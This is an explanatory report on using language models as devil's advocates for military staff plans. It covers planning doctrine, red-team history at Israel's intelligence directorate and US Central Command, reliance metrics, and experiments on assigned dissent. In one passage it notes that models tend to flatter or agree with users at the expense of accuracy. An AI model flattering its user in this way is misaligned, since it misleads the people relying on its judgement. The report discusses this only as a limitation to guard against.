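# Language models as devil's advocates and red-team critics of military staff plans

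## What it means for a machine to criticise a military plan

A devil's advocate is a person or system assigned to argue against the view a group favours, whether or not it believes the argument. Military staffs, the groups of officers who plan operations for a commander, have long appointed people to argue against their own plans so that they find the weaknesses before an enemy does. Since 2023 officers have also tried giving this job to large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The model questions the plan's assumptions, looks for overlooked risks or argues the adversary's side, while people still write the plan.

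In an invented example, a brigade staff has two days to plan a river crossing. By the first evening its officers have settled on the northern of two sites, which the commander liked from the start. The operations officer gives the draft to a language model and asks it to suppose that the crossing has failed and list the claims in the plan that would explain the failure if they were false. The model returns six objections. Four repeat worries the staff has already dealt with. One is wrong because the model has confused two roads. The sixth concerns the plan's assumption that bridging equipment from a neighbouring division will arrive by four in the morning, which nobody has checked with the division.

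### From the mission to the order

The US Army's planning routine, the military decision-making process, has seven steps, which the Army Study Guide's *Military Decision Making Process MDMP* lists in order: the staff receives the mission, analyses it, develops possible courses of action, analyses each of these, compares them, gets one approved and produces the orders. Joint staffs, which plan for forces from several services, follow nearly the same sequence. The U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)* includes "wargaming" in the name of the step that analyses courses of action.

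The brigade at the river starts planning when a higher headquarters sends it the mission. In mission analysis, the staff works out what the order requires, collects facts about the ground, the enemy and its own forces, and fills the gaps with assumptions. It then develops courses of action, which are possible ways to carry out the mission. In this case they are a northern crossing and a southern one. The staff analyses each one in a wargame, playing it through as action, reaction and counteraction, and someone adjudicates, deciding the result of each turn. The staff then compares the courses of action, the commander chooses one, and the staff writes the order.

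*The Marine Corps Planning Process*, from the Marine Corps Association, already includes five tests in this routine for any course of action: it should be feasible with the time, space and resources available, acceptable in cost, suitable to the task and purpose, distinguishable from the other candidates, and complete. A staff can apply all five honestly and still miss the problem with the bridging equipment, because the tests rely on the planners' assumptions about what is available. If they assume the bridges will arrive at four, they will judge the northern crossing feasible.

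*JMAP and Avoiding Groupthink* (2023), an Australian War College paper in The Forge, identifies three points where a red team can help in the Australian planning process, which is similar to the American one. When planners first frame the problem, a red team can offer a rival account before they settle on one, and add to the list of assumptions. In mission analysis, it can ask whether the mission as issued still fits the situation, prompting planners to check with the headquarters that issued it. During the wargame, it can object when one side behaves too conveniently. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, goes further and calls for trained critics at every step. Oren counted ten mentions of red teaming in the US Army's planning manual, which is more than 400 pages long and describes a deliberate role for red teams in the wargame. Both papers base their arguments on doctrine, and Oren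 also uses history and interviews, but neither compares plans made with and without a red team.

The timing of the criticism also matters. The brigade's model was used after the staff had developed its courses of action but before it wargamed them. By then the officers had grown attached to the north, but a telephone call could still help. If the same objection had come during orders production, the staff would have had to weigh it against a half-written order.

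### Testing the reasoning and playing the enemy

In this report, red teaming means structured, independent challenge of a plan's assumptions, logic and blind spots. Software firms use the term differently, to mean probing AI systems or networks for weaknesses. A red cell is a group that plays the enemy in a wargame or exercise. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) warns that people often confuse red teaming with red cells.

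Alexandra Gerber, a RAND researcher who served on the red team of US Central Command in 2012 and 2013, argues in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (2026) that wargaming exposes weaknesses in a plan's execution, while red teaming exposes flaws in its conception. A plan can do well in the game and still rest on a false belief about partner forces, supplies or politics. In the river example, the intelligence officer playing the enemy may skilfully shell the northern site and move reserves towards it. But the bridging equipment will still arrive at four o'clock in every run, because it is on the friendly side of the map and no player has a reason to interfere with it.

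Gerber's own examples are larger. In 2013 the command's plans assumed that Afghan security forces could keep the Taliban from retaking control after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team challenged both assumptions. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but struggled to use them, because they had no clear way to write a contingency plan without an order and no duty to present the alternatives to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad lasted until December 2024. Both cases are strong illustrations of what a red team looks for, but a former member picked them afterwards, and they do not show how often the same team raised alarms that came to nothing. Judging any critic, human or machine, would require that number.

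Military staffs do not always separate criticising a plan from playing the enemy. In British doctrine, as The Forge describes it, the intelligence cell plays the enemy while the red team watches and gives advice, but Oren notes that American red teams often play the enemy themselves. A language model's role depends on the instruction it is given. "Find the claims this plan depends on" asks it to criticise the plan, while "you command the force on the far bank" asks it to play the enemy, and success at one is poor evidence that it can do the other.

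### Assumptions, groupthink and anchoring

A planning assumption is a claim that planners take as true without proof so that they can continue planning, and the plan then depends on it. Assumptions are necessary, because a staff that waited for proof of everything would never issue an order. They become a problem when people stop treating them as assumptions, as the brigade did once it had put "the bridges arrive at four" in the timetable. Gerber sorts planning failures into biases, blind spots and unevaluated assumptions, and considers the last the most dangerous.

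Groupthink occurs when members of a group come to agree because they value unity over testing the decision. Rank, deadlines, fatigue and the need to go on working together encourage it in headquarters. The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates the closely related pressure of consensus with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Engineers and managers at NASA knew that the rocket boosters had a dangerous flaw and that cold weather would make it worse. Some did not adequately report their concerns to their superiors, partly because others kept quiet.

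Anchoring is the influence of the first proposal seen on every later judgement, and it can affect a planner working alone. A planner who starts from the northern crossing can then treat every feature of the southern one as a departure that needs justification. The two faults reinforce each other when the first proposal comes from someone senior, and The Forge identifies early suggestions from a commander or senior planner as the ones a team is likely to fixate on.

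A language model is appealing as a critic because it can criticise a plan without risking a bad performance report. Formal red teams are also slow to set up and often unaffordable, as the UK Ministry of Defence concedes, and American commands have disbanded many of theirs. But the model's input is the plan, so it too starts from the plan's northern crossing. Models also tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Instructing a model to attack the plan counteracts this tendency but does not guarantee useful criticism.

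### Language models in headquarters

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to follow instructions. It can argue fluently for or against almost any position, so it is easy to use as a critic, but the fluency of an objection is weak evidence that the objection is good. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, and by September 2026 it offered Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reported one official's count of 1.7 million users among 3 million personnel, with about 500,000 using generative AI nearly every day, and a plan to extend such models to secret and top-secret networks. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users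 in one week*, reported a weekly figure higher than that total. Neither figure measures how many people use the platform to test plans rather than for other work, such as drafting memos. The department launched a second system, the Agent Network, on 25 June 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Its agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks under human supervision, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* includes an assurance that the network does not select or strike targets on its own.

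That release is better evidence of intent than of use. The Agent Network is one of the department's "pace-setting projects". In August, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department had missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations across these projects and had said nothing about their status.

### Critic framing and recommender framing

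The same AI model can be framed as a recommender or a critic. A recommender states which option it judges best, and people accept or reject that option. A critic attacks or questions an option that people or another AI have put forward, and offers no answer of its own.

Most of the systems the US military has announced are closer to recommenders than critics. The Agent Network supplies options, as did a system tried at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, which produced courses of action in under a minute. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of that system's solutions were rated viable, against 48 per cent for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. It adds that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, that the trial was a two-week sprint, and that one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" which experienced planners still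 had to finish. Fewer systems act as critics, though trials in exercises, including a brigade's at Fort Polk, Louisiana, have used models to question as well as advise.

When a model recommends a plan, its proposal may be the first the staff sees, so the staff may anchor on it. When a model acts as a critic, the staff has already had to think its way to a plan. This is the main argument for using a model as a critic, and it is reasonable, but there is still a danger that the staff will defer to the model's criticism. Kane and Chaudhry worry about automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, because models write articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. An articulate objection could similarly lead a tired staff to abandon a good plan.

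The difference between the framings can also disappear. If there are only two possible crossings, a convincing argument against the northern one is in effect a recommendation of the southern one, whatever the model was instructed to do.

### Measuring trust

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Trust is an attitude, though, and people can report high trust in a system while ignoring it. Researchers therefore also measure reliance, which is what people do with the advice. In their review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. As rates, the two measures are:

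- Over-reliance = wrong final decisions on cases where the AI was wrong, divided by all cases where the AI was wrong.
- Under-reliance = wrong final decisions on cases where the AI was right, divided by all cases where the AI was right.

In an invented example, an officer judges 50 draft plans as sound or unsound, with an AI adviser giving a verdict on each. The adviser is right on 40 plans and wrong on 10. The officer misjudges 4 of the 10 plans the adviser got wrong, an over-reliance rate of 40 per cent, and 6 of the 40 it got right, an under-reliance rate of 15 per cent. The officer is therefore right on 40 of the 50 plans. A second officer who copies every verdict is also right on 40, but with an over-reliance rate of 100 per cent and an under-reliance rate of zero. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore miss the difference in how the two officers rely on the adviser.

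The formulas have a weakness even for a recommender. They use only the final decision, and the first officer may have been wrong about three of those four plans before seeing any advice. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view. They contrast it with an "appropriateness" view, which also records the person's initial decision and what happened when person and machine disagreed. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, ten used each view and two used another method. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the typical numbers describe people doing unfamiliar tasks more than officers doing their own work.

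The difficulty is greater for a critic, because both formulas depend on whether the AI was right. A recommender's verdict is a claim about the plan, but a devil's advocate is assigned to object and would have objected to a good plan too, so its objection doesn't state what it believes. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the minority view, so an experimenter can fairly score it as right or wrong.

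Scoring the assigned critic anyway gives odd results. Suppose it attacks all 50 plans in a pile, of which 40 are sound and 10 are unsound. If each attack counts as a verdict of "unsound", the critic is right 20 per cent of the time. In a pile with 25 of each, its accuracy rises to 50 per cent, though its behaviour is the same. A staff that approves every plan in the first pile without reading the objections scores 0 per cent for over-reliance and 100 per cent for under-reliance, but those figures don't measure whether any objection deserved attention.

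One way around this is to have the critic attack another AI's recommendation. That recommendation is right or wrong, so the formulas apply to it, and an experimenter can test whether the critic makes people less likely to follow it when it is wrong. Another is to judge the objections one by one, recording how many identify a real fault, how many real faults go unmentioned, and which objections people act on. This takes more labour and a panel able to agree on what counts as a fault, but it comes closer to measuring what a staff wants from a critic. For example, the brigade at the river might dismiss five of the six objections, act on the sixth by telephoning the division and securing the bridges, and still cross in the north as planned. If the experimenter recorded only the choice of crossing, the staff would appear to have ignored the critic.

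## The military tradition of organised dissent

The devil's advocate takes its name from a post in the Roman Catholic Church. When supporters proposed someone for sainthood, a church lawyer called the *advocatus diaboli* had to argue against the candidate, attacking weak testimony, doubtful miracles and faults of character. The post lasted close to 400 years, according to *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a Hebrew-language history of critical review in Israeli intelligence. Pope John Paul II ended most of the post's adversarial role in 1983.

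The Catholic Church's devil's advocate was a lawyer whose job was to object to a candidate for sainthood, so nobody had to take his objections as disloyalty. The candidate's side also had to answer them before the case could go forward. Armies have copied the protection for objectors more readily than the requirement to answer them.

### Israel's control department

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had seen signs of it, but its leaders believed that Egypt would not start a war it could not win. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a permanent devil's advocate, and the military intelligence directorate, Aman, set up a control department to fill that role. Israelis also call the department *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

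Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, described how the office was meant to work. Its staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They regularly wrote papers against the analysts' assessments and sent them directly to the director's office and all major decision-makers, so an offended department head could not block them. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely. Any analyst could criticise his or her own department in a "different opinion" memo, and Kuperwasser wrote that senior officers did not hold this against anyone. Analysts seldom wrote these memos. He suggested that official assessments might already include their views, but analysts who feared for their careers would also have kept quiet. Kuperwasser had headed the research division until 2006, so his favourable account was of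 people who criticised his own work.

Aman's control department sometimes argued against alarm. Before Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon in May 2000, Aman's analysts predicted that Hezbollah might come to pose a severe threat to northern Israel. The department issued a counter-analysis, according to the BESA Center's *The Intelligence Dimension of the IDF's Flight from South Lebanon*. An appointed objector will sound hopeful when the analysts are pessimistic, so readers cannot tell from the counter-analysis what its writer believes.

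Sternberg and his co-authors had access to internal documents, and their account is less flattering than Kuperwasser's. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of their book by Kobi Michael, summarises the difficulties. The department's job is to unsettle analysts, which strains relations with them and makes the job harder over time. Critics who work too far from the analysts miss discussions and details, which weakens their papers. The assessment they want to challenge is often too vague or mixes several arguments. Sternberg and his co-authors recommend a middle way between confrontation and conversation. They also find that the department was most effective when the director of Aman trusted its head. Attempts to build similar bodies in Israel's two other main intelligence services largely failed.

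The paper judges the department by whether it made analysts compete over interpretations, not by whether it turned out to be right. This is fair because an assigned objector's papers are not forecasts. But the department could pass that test even in a year when nobody acted on anything it wrote.

### The warnings of September 2023

On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the surprise attack of 1973, Hamas fighters crossed from Gaza into southern Israel and killed about 1,200 people. The head of the control department had warned of a confrontation four times in the preceding three weeks. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the officer sent notes to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an intelligence branch meeting on the 26th, and repeated the warning to the head of military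 intelligence on the 27th. The officer argued that Hamas would act soon because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

This account is based on a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the attack, which Israel's Channel 12 later reported. Investigators could easily check the dates of the notes because they went to so many offices, but when writing the letter the officer already knew which of the department's papers had proved correct.

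By 2023 the department consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell (2024) in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*. They doubt that more staff would have persuaded leaders who were sure that Hamas wanted quiet. People who sincerely believed an attack was coming also failed to persuade their superiors. A sergeant in signals intelligence warned that Hamas was rehearsing a captured attack plan, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. A senior commander threatened a border sentry with court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". Kuperwasser's assurance about tolerance for dissent may have been true for analysts in 2007, but officers did not show that tolerance to junior soldiers on the Gaza border in 2023.

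The notes reached the right people at the top, but that was not enough. They were easy to set aside because they gave a reason for an attack "soon" but no day, place or method. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, later said that a single hour's warning would have changed everything for him. The notes could not have given him that hour. They might have led headquarters to take the sentries more seriously when they reported people with maps examining the ground and digging holes at the fence. But the first known request from a senior officer for a sceptical reading of the Gaza intelligence came in the early hours of 7 October.

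Writers on the 2023 failure disagree about the remedy. Bar-Joseph, in the Hebrew article *Between Two Failures*, finds that the mechanisms of control and doubt failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. He also blames a severe failure to collect information, which a critic of assessments could not have fixed. Hertz, in the Hebrew essay *On Surprise, Framing and Intelligence Research*, considers the department an "artificial mechanism" that cannot challenge how analysts frame a problem. Hertz wants every study to set out the full range of an enemy's possible actions and to test its forecasts against events. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* (2024) recommends training all analysts in structured challenge, including devil's advocacy, rather than relying on a few appointed contrarians.

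Giving everyone the duty can also fail. In 2011 the US Director of National Intelligence abolished the post of national intelligence officer for warning, arguing that all analysts were responsible for warning in their own areas. But analysts receive little or no training in warning, as Hanauer and Connell point out, so the change removed the one official assigned to it without preparing anyone else to take over.

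### The school at Fort Leavenworth

American red teaming grew out of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and failed to foresee that removing members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public life could feed an insurgency. In 2004 the Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to teach officers to recognise their own biases and challenge assumptions. Gerber writes that within a decade many combatant commands, the headquarters responsible for US operations in a region or field, had adopted its methods.

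One of the basic techniques is the key assumptions check. An essay from the Australian Command and Staff College in The Forge (2023) describes the four-step version in the British *Red Teaming Handbook*:

1. Write a short account of the situation or problem.
2. Mark the assumptions that the account states openly.
3. Mark those it only implies, often with words such as "generally", "typically" or "experience has shown".
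4. Ask of each implied assumption whether it is still valid, and how the plan changes if it is not.

The brigade at the river might write, "Division bridging typically arrives on schedule, so the first vehicles cross at five." The word "typically" hides the assumption that tonight will be like other nights. If that assumption is wrong, the first vehicles wait on the near bank in daylight. The check takes a few minutes, but it can only find assumptions that leave some trace in the written account.

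In a premortem, planners imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. Because the failure is assumed, a junior officer can name a weakness without predicting that the commander's plan will fail. A staff can give a language model the same instruction, as the brigade did.

In "Four ways of seeing", the planner writes down how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. Suppose the brigade sees its southern crossing as an obvious feint, while the enemy thinks the brigade is cautious and expects it to choose the easier southern bank. The enemy may then keep its reserves in the south, which would make the feint more useful than the staff thought.

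Oren illustrates this technique with the Allied deception before the Normandy landings of 1944, when a fictitious army under General Patton kept German forces near Calais. The planners worked 60 years before the school opened, so the case gives no evidence about red-team training. Oren's other example of a success, the 1989 invasion of Panama, rests largely on an interview with a retired brigadier general 35 years later. A RAND study of structured techniques in US intelligence, cited by Hanauer and Connell, offers somewhat better evidence. It found that reports using the techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports did. Broader coverage is useful, but it does not show that readers made better decisions.

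The Army defunded the school in October 2021 and moved its $2.5 million to other priorities. Oren found 235 positions for certified red-team members across the active Army, National Guard and Army Reserve in the Army's force records for 5 September 2024. The figure does not show how many of these positions were filled by trained people. Oren also counted 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps planning manual and ten in the Army manual.

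How often a planning manual mentions a topic is weak evidence of what staffs do. According to the essay in The Forge, the Australian joint planning manual refers to assumptions 62 times but concentrates on identifying and listing them, and gives little help with testing whether they are valid.

### Independence on paper

US joint doctrine defines a red team as a trained group that can independently explore alternatives in plans and operations, including from the viewpoints of adversaries and others. The definition appears in an appendix to the joint planning manual. The British planning manual covers red teaming in its main text, and a separate handbook describes the techniques. NATO calls much the same practice "alternative analysis" and stresses independent thought and a different perspective. Australia's joint planning procedures omit red teaming, but a more general Australian planning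 publication gives it one sentence and a footnote to the American handbook.

Independence is hard to keep in a working headquarters. The Australian War College paper in The Forge recommends some separation between the red team and the planners, so that the team does not gradually adopt the planners' consensus. It also recommends that the team do its own parallel analysis as facts and assumptions change, which requires steady contact with the planners. The Israeli department's history suggests that a red team needs both the separation and the up-to-date analysis, and that a small team will struggle to manage them together. The Forge paper advises that a tired or small team contribute less often and aim for higher quality.

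Successive US joint publications encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, but many commands kept only their red cells and disbanded the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning. A headquarters could therefore use the doctrine's terms without having anyone assigned to challenge the plan.

### What happened at Central Command

In 2013, planners at US Central Command did not dismiss the red team's doubts about Afghan forces and Assad's fall, but the plans stayed the same. The most useful part of Gerber's account explains why.

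Everyone involved could agree with the red team that Assad might survive and still change nothing. The next step would be a contingency plan for a Syria still under his rule, but a planner had no clear way to start one without an order, and the people who could give the order might never hear of the alternative. Pushing for one anyway would complicate an already complex effort, and the planner had no incentive to do that.

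The two challenges are not equally strong evidence of foresight. Planners expected Assad to fall soon, but he stayed in power for another 11 years, so the red team was right over any period in which a 2013 plan could have mattered. The team also said that Afghan government forces *might* not be capable of holding the country, a claim so loosely worded that it would have been hard to prove wrong. Those forces fought on for eight years and collapsed as American troops left.

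Central Command's team had no guaranteed access to decision-makers. Israel's control department had that access, but its warnings still had no visible effect. Access helps only if decision-makers are required to respond to the warnings they receive.

### Objections to red teams

Gerber takes up four complaints from planners and commanders, the most practical of which is delay. Gerber answers that checking work as it proceeds is prudent, and that finding out during an operation that partner forces cannot keep fighting is far worse than finding out in a briefing room. This is true of plans that contain a serious flaw, but a staff also has to spend time checking plans that have none.

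The reply leaves out how much time the checks take, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose one plan in ten has a hidden flaw that would wreck it, the red team finds half of these flaws, and the staff acts on half of those found. One check in 40 then prevents a failure. At six hours a check, that is 240 hours of checking for each failure prevented, plus the time spent on false alarms. A regional headquarters that revises a war plan over many months could easily spare that time. The brigade at the river has only 48 hours in all, and a six-hour check takes time its battalions need to prepare. If the staff acted on every flaw the team found, each prevented failure would take 120 hours of checking, so a better process for handling findings would also weaken the complaint about delay.

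Gerber partly accepts this, recommending permanent red teams for headquarters with continuous, high-stakes planning, such as European Command. Headquarters that plan less often, such as Africa Command, might instead bring in outside reviewers for major exercises and updates. Oren wants trained red-team members down to brigade and battalion level, serving as an extra duty, but concedes that red teaming may lengthen planning because its methods are unfamiliar. Any delay matters more at lower headquarters, which have less time to plan.

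The second complaint is that constant challenge damages cooperation. Gerber replies that red teams exist to test a plan's logic before the plan is settled, which supports the commander's leadership. That reply describes the team's intent, but the complaint is about how planners feel and behave afterwards. In Israel, the control department's methods strained its relations with analysts over decades, which supports the complaint. Gerber also writes that "irritation was the point". A commander can reasonably decide that the irritation is worthwhile, but should expect to lose some goodwill. Psychologists have tested in laboratories whether people resent or discount an objector who is only playing a part.

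Planners also point out that they already wargame. Gerber answers by distinguishing flaws in execution from flaws in conception, but in practice wargaming and organised dissent overlap. Hanauer and Connell suggest that Israeli analysts could have wargamed the captured Hamas plan to test their mistaken belief that it was beyond the group's ability. According to the staff college essay in The Forge, British doctrine warns that wargames are only as good as their participants and do not predict well enough. A wargame can test an assumption if its designers allow the assumption to fail. Gerber is right that most staffs need both methods, because a staff that has not noticed an assumption will not build its failure into the game.

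### Putting the rejection on record

The remaining complaint is that red teams find problems and nothing changes. Gerber agrees, and blames the system around the team. When findings reach a commander only as optional briefings, and planners need not explain why they rejected an alternative, warnings are easy to ignore. Gerber would require red teams to present their findings to commanders, and would require planners to write down why they set a finding aside.

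Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, is the model for recording objections and the responses to them. As Gerber describes the 2015 revision, intelligence products must identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document the reasons for setting those alternatives aside. For the brigade at the river, an entry might read, "Objection: nobody has confirmed the bridging for 0400. Response: division says 0600, crossing moved to 0700." A rejection could be just as short: "Objection: the enemy may hold reserves in the south. Set aside: reconnaissance found none at 1800." The second entry lets the commander question the reason for the rejection and see that it may be out of date after 1800.

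This restores the part of the church procedure that armies left out. It would have addressed one of the obstacles at Central Command, because the commander would have heard that Assad might survive. Writing a contingency plan would still have required an order, but a commander who had heard the finding could have given it.

The Israeli case is a harder test. Officers who were certain that Hamas wanted quiet could have written "Hamas is deterred" beside each of the September notes and moved on. A rule requiring them to cite evidence would at least have made them consider the captured plan and the sentries' reports, but no rule can make a convinced reader weigh them fairly. The entries could also become standard phrases. Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, according to which organisations often "enroll red teaming for optics", and an organisation could keep such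 a form for appearances even if nobody read it. Gerber offers the directive as a precedent but gives no evidence that it improved judgements.

Two of Gerber's other proposals would make empty entries harder to write. Every review of a plan would include a mandatory audit of its core assumptions, so planners would have to re-examine old reasons. Forecasts would also prompt them to reconsider an assumption when events moved away from it. For example, if Central Command had recorded a hypothetical 70 per cent chance in early 2013 that Assad would be gone within a year, planners could have watched the estimate fall and asked at what point the plan should change.

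### Warnings that came to nothing

Writers chose almost all the cases in this history because they knew the outcome. After a disaster, investigators look for someone who predicted it, and they usually find one. Nobody has published how many of the warnings from the Israeli department or the Central Command team proved wrong.

The missing number of warnings that proved wrong is probably large, because Israel's control department deliberately wrote about unlikely disasters. Suppose such an office writes 20 papers a year and one comes true in a decade. A director who ignores all of them will be right 199 times out of 200, but the remaining case may be a catastrophe. Until then, ignoring the critic will look like good judgement to headquarters staff, possibly for years.

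The selection also hides successes. If a red team persuades a brigade to check its bridging and the crossing goes well, there is no failure to investigate and little reason to write about the red team's advice. A log of findings, replies and results would help with both problems, but some warnings would still be hard to score. According to some reports, Hamas first planned its attack for Passover in spring 2023 and called it off after noticing changes in how Israeli forces were deployed. The Israeli military then treated the episode as a false alarm, although the alert may have prevented the attack.

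## Experiments on human devil's advocates

Experiments give better evidence than historical cases of how dissent affects a decision, because researchers can give many groups the same problem and vary the kind of dissent each group meets. In a historical case, no one can know what the headquarters would have decided without its objector. Researchers in business schools and psychology departments ran most of these experiments, usually with students, and much of the work drew on a book about American foreign policy.

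### Janis's cases and later tests

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis examined American decisions that went badly, including the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. He found close-knit groups whose members kept their doubts to themselves or pressed others to drop theirs. He compared these with decisions he thought sound, such as the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. President Kennedy had many of the same advisers for the Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis, so Janis credited the improvement to a change in how they worked.

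Janis's remedies, which Regent University summarises, include appointing one or more devil's advocates, having leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, having several groups work on the question in parallel, and having outside experts challenge the core members. Janis recommended these measures as a package, and his cases cannot show how much the devil's advocate adds to the rest. He also chose the cases knowing how they had ended.

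Later tests supported only parts of Janis's groupthink theory. In a 1977 laboratory study, Flowers found that groups whose leader pushed a solution early proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but close-knit groups did no worse than others. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) used historical accounts to rate the group dynamics in Janis's cases. Their ratings largely matched his classification of the decisions as good or bad, but faults in procedure predicted groupthink while cohesion and outside threat did not. These results are mildly encouraging for a headquarters, which can change its procedures more easily than its officers' loyalty to one another, but neither study tested a devil's advocate.

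### Devil's advocacy against consensus

Management researchers did test one, usually against two other ways of reaching a decision. Tung and Quaddus (2001), in *Conflict Management in Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus-Based Decision Making Approaches*, describe how a typical group uses each:

- In devil's advocacy, half the group develops assumptions and a plan. The other half then looks for faults, and the planners revise their work wherever they find a criticism valid. The two halves repeat this until both accept the result.
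- In dialectical inquiry, half the group develops a plan from one set of assumptions, and the other half develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions. They debate the two plans before the whole group settles on assumptions and a strategy.
- In the consensus method, everyone works together towards a shared view of the problem and its solution.

In the river example, a devil's advocate would argue against the northern crossing. Dialectical inquiry would have half the staff plan a crossing on the assumption that the bridging equipment will arrive late.

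Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students analyse a company case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. The first two methods, which build in conflict, led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. This is a real drawback of the conflict methods for a staff, which has to carry out its plan as well as choose it.

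Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offered a reason why the conflict methods led to better decisions. Groups using either conflict method produced better work than the average of their members, while consensus groups did not, so talking until everyone agreed had added little to what members could do alone. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared the methods among fast-rising middle managers instead of students, and the conflict methods again did better than consensus.

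The quality scores in these experiments are judges' opinions of a business strategy, because a company case has no known correct answer. A recommendation that considers more objections may look better to a judge without being more likely to succeed.

Schwenk pooled the experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. People exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), who describe this as a finding about individuals. In some of the experiments, no advocate was in the room. In the 1984 experiment *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants read the critique or watched it on videotape and then produced their own strategies for a company, much as an officer might read a language model's objections on a screen and then revise a plan.

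Dialectical inquiry has not kept the small lead it had in 1986. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies, starting with the first in 1969. Experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies favoured dialectical inquiry. The difference could come from the participants, who were mostly students in the experiments and practising managers in the field studies, or from the lack of control groups in the case studies. Fjermestad also points out that the experiments left out leadership. This matters for military use because student groups have no commander who favoured one plan from the start.

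The effect of devil's advocacy also depends on the task. Tung and Quaddus cite a 1993 study by Murrell and colleagues, who found that it helped on tasks where a group succeeds if any one member finds the answer, hurt on tasks where members' contributions add up, and made no difference where the weakest member sets the limit. Copying grid references into 12 annexes is not a task that benefits, but finding the unchecked bridging assumption is, because only one officer needs to notice it.

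### Assigned and authentic dissent

These experiments compared an assigned objector with no objector, whereas Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared assigned objectors with sincere ones. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), she describes two experiments that she and her colleagues published in 2001.

In one experiment, four people sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing among eight bands from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Pretests had shown that people would favour a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000. On the first ballot, each participant learned that two others agreed with her. The remaining member, person B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. In some groups the high award was B's true opinion,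 and in others the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The computer supplied everyone else's messages, so B's arguments were identical in both versions.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Participants who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the authentic dissent group did, a response psychologists call bolstering.

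Nemeth concludes that a devil's advocate has the opposite of its intended effect, but her comparison supports a narrower claim. Participants bolstered their initial views more with a devil's advocate than with an authentic dissenter. A devil's advocate could still be better than no dissent. The case also had no correct award, so more balanced thinking did not necessarily mean a better decision.

The other experiment tested whether the advocate's own beliefs mattered. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. The accomplice appeared in one of four ways:

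- as a member who disagreed;
- as a devil's advocate whose own view nobody knew;
- as a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the majority;
- as a devil's advocate who was known to believe the objections.

Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and their solutions were more creative. The three devil's advocates did not differ on any measure. Participants knew that one of these advocates held the same view as the authentic dissenter, and they read the same words from both, so the experimenter's request to play the part was enough to remove the benefit.

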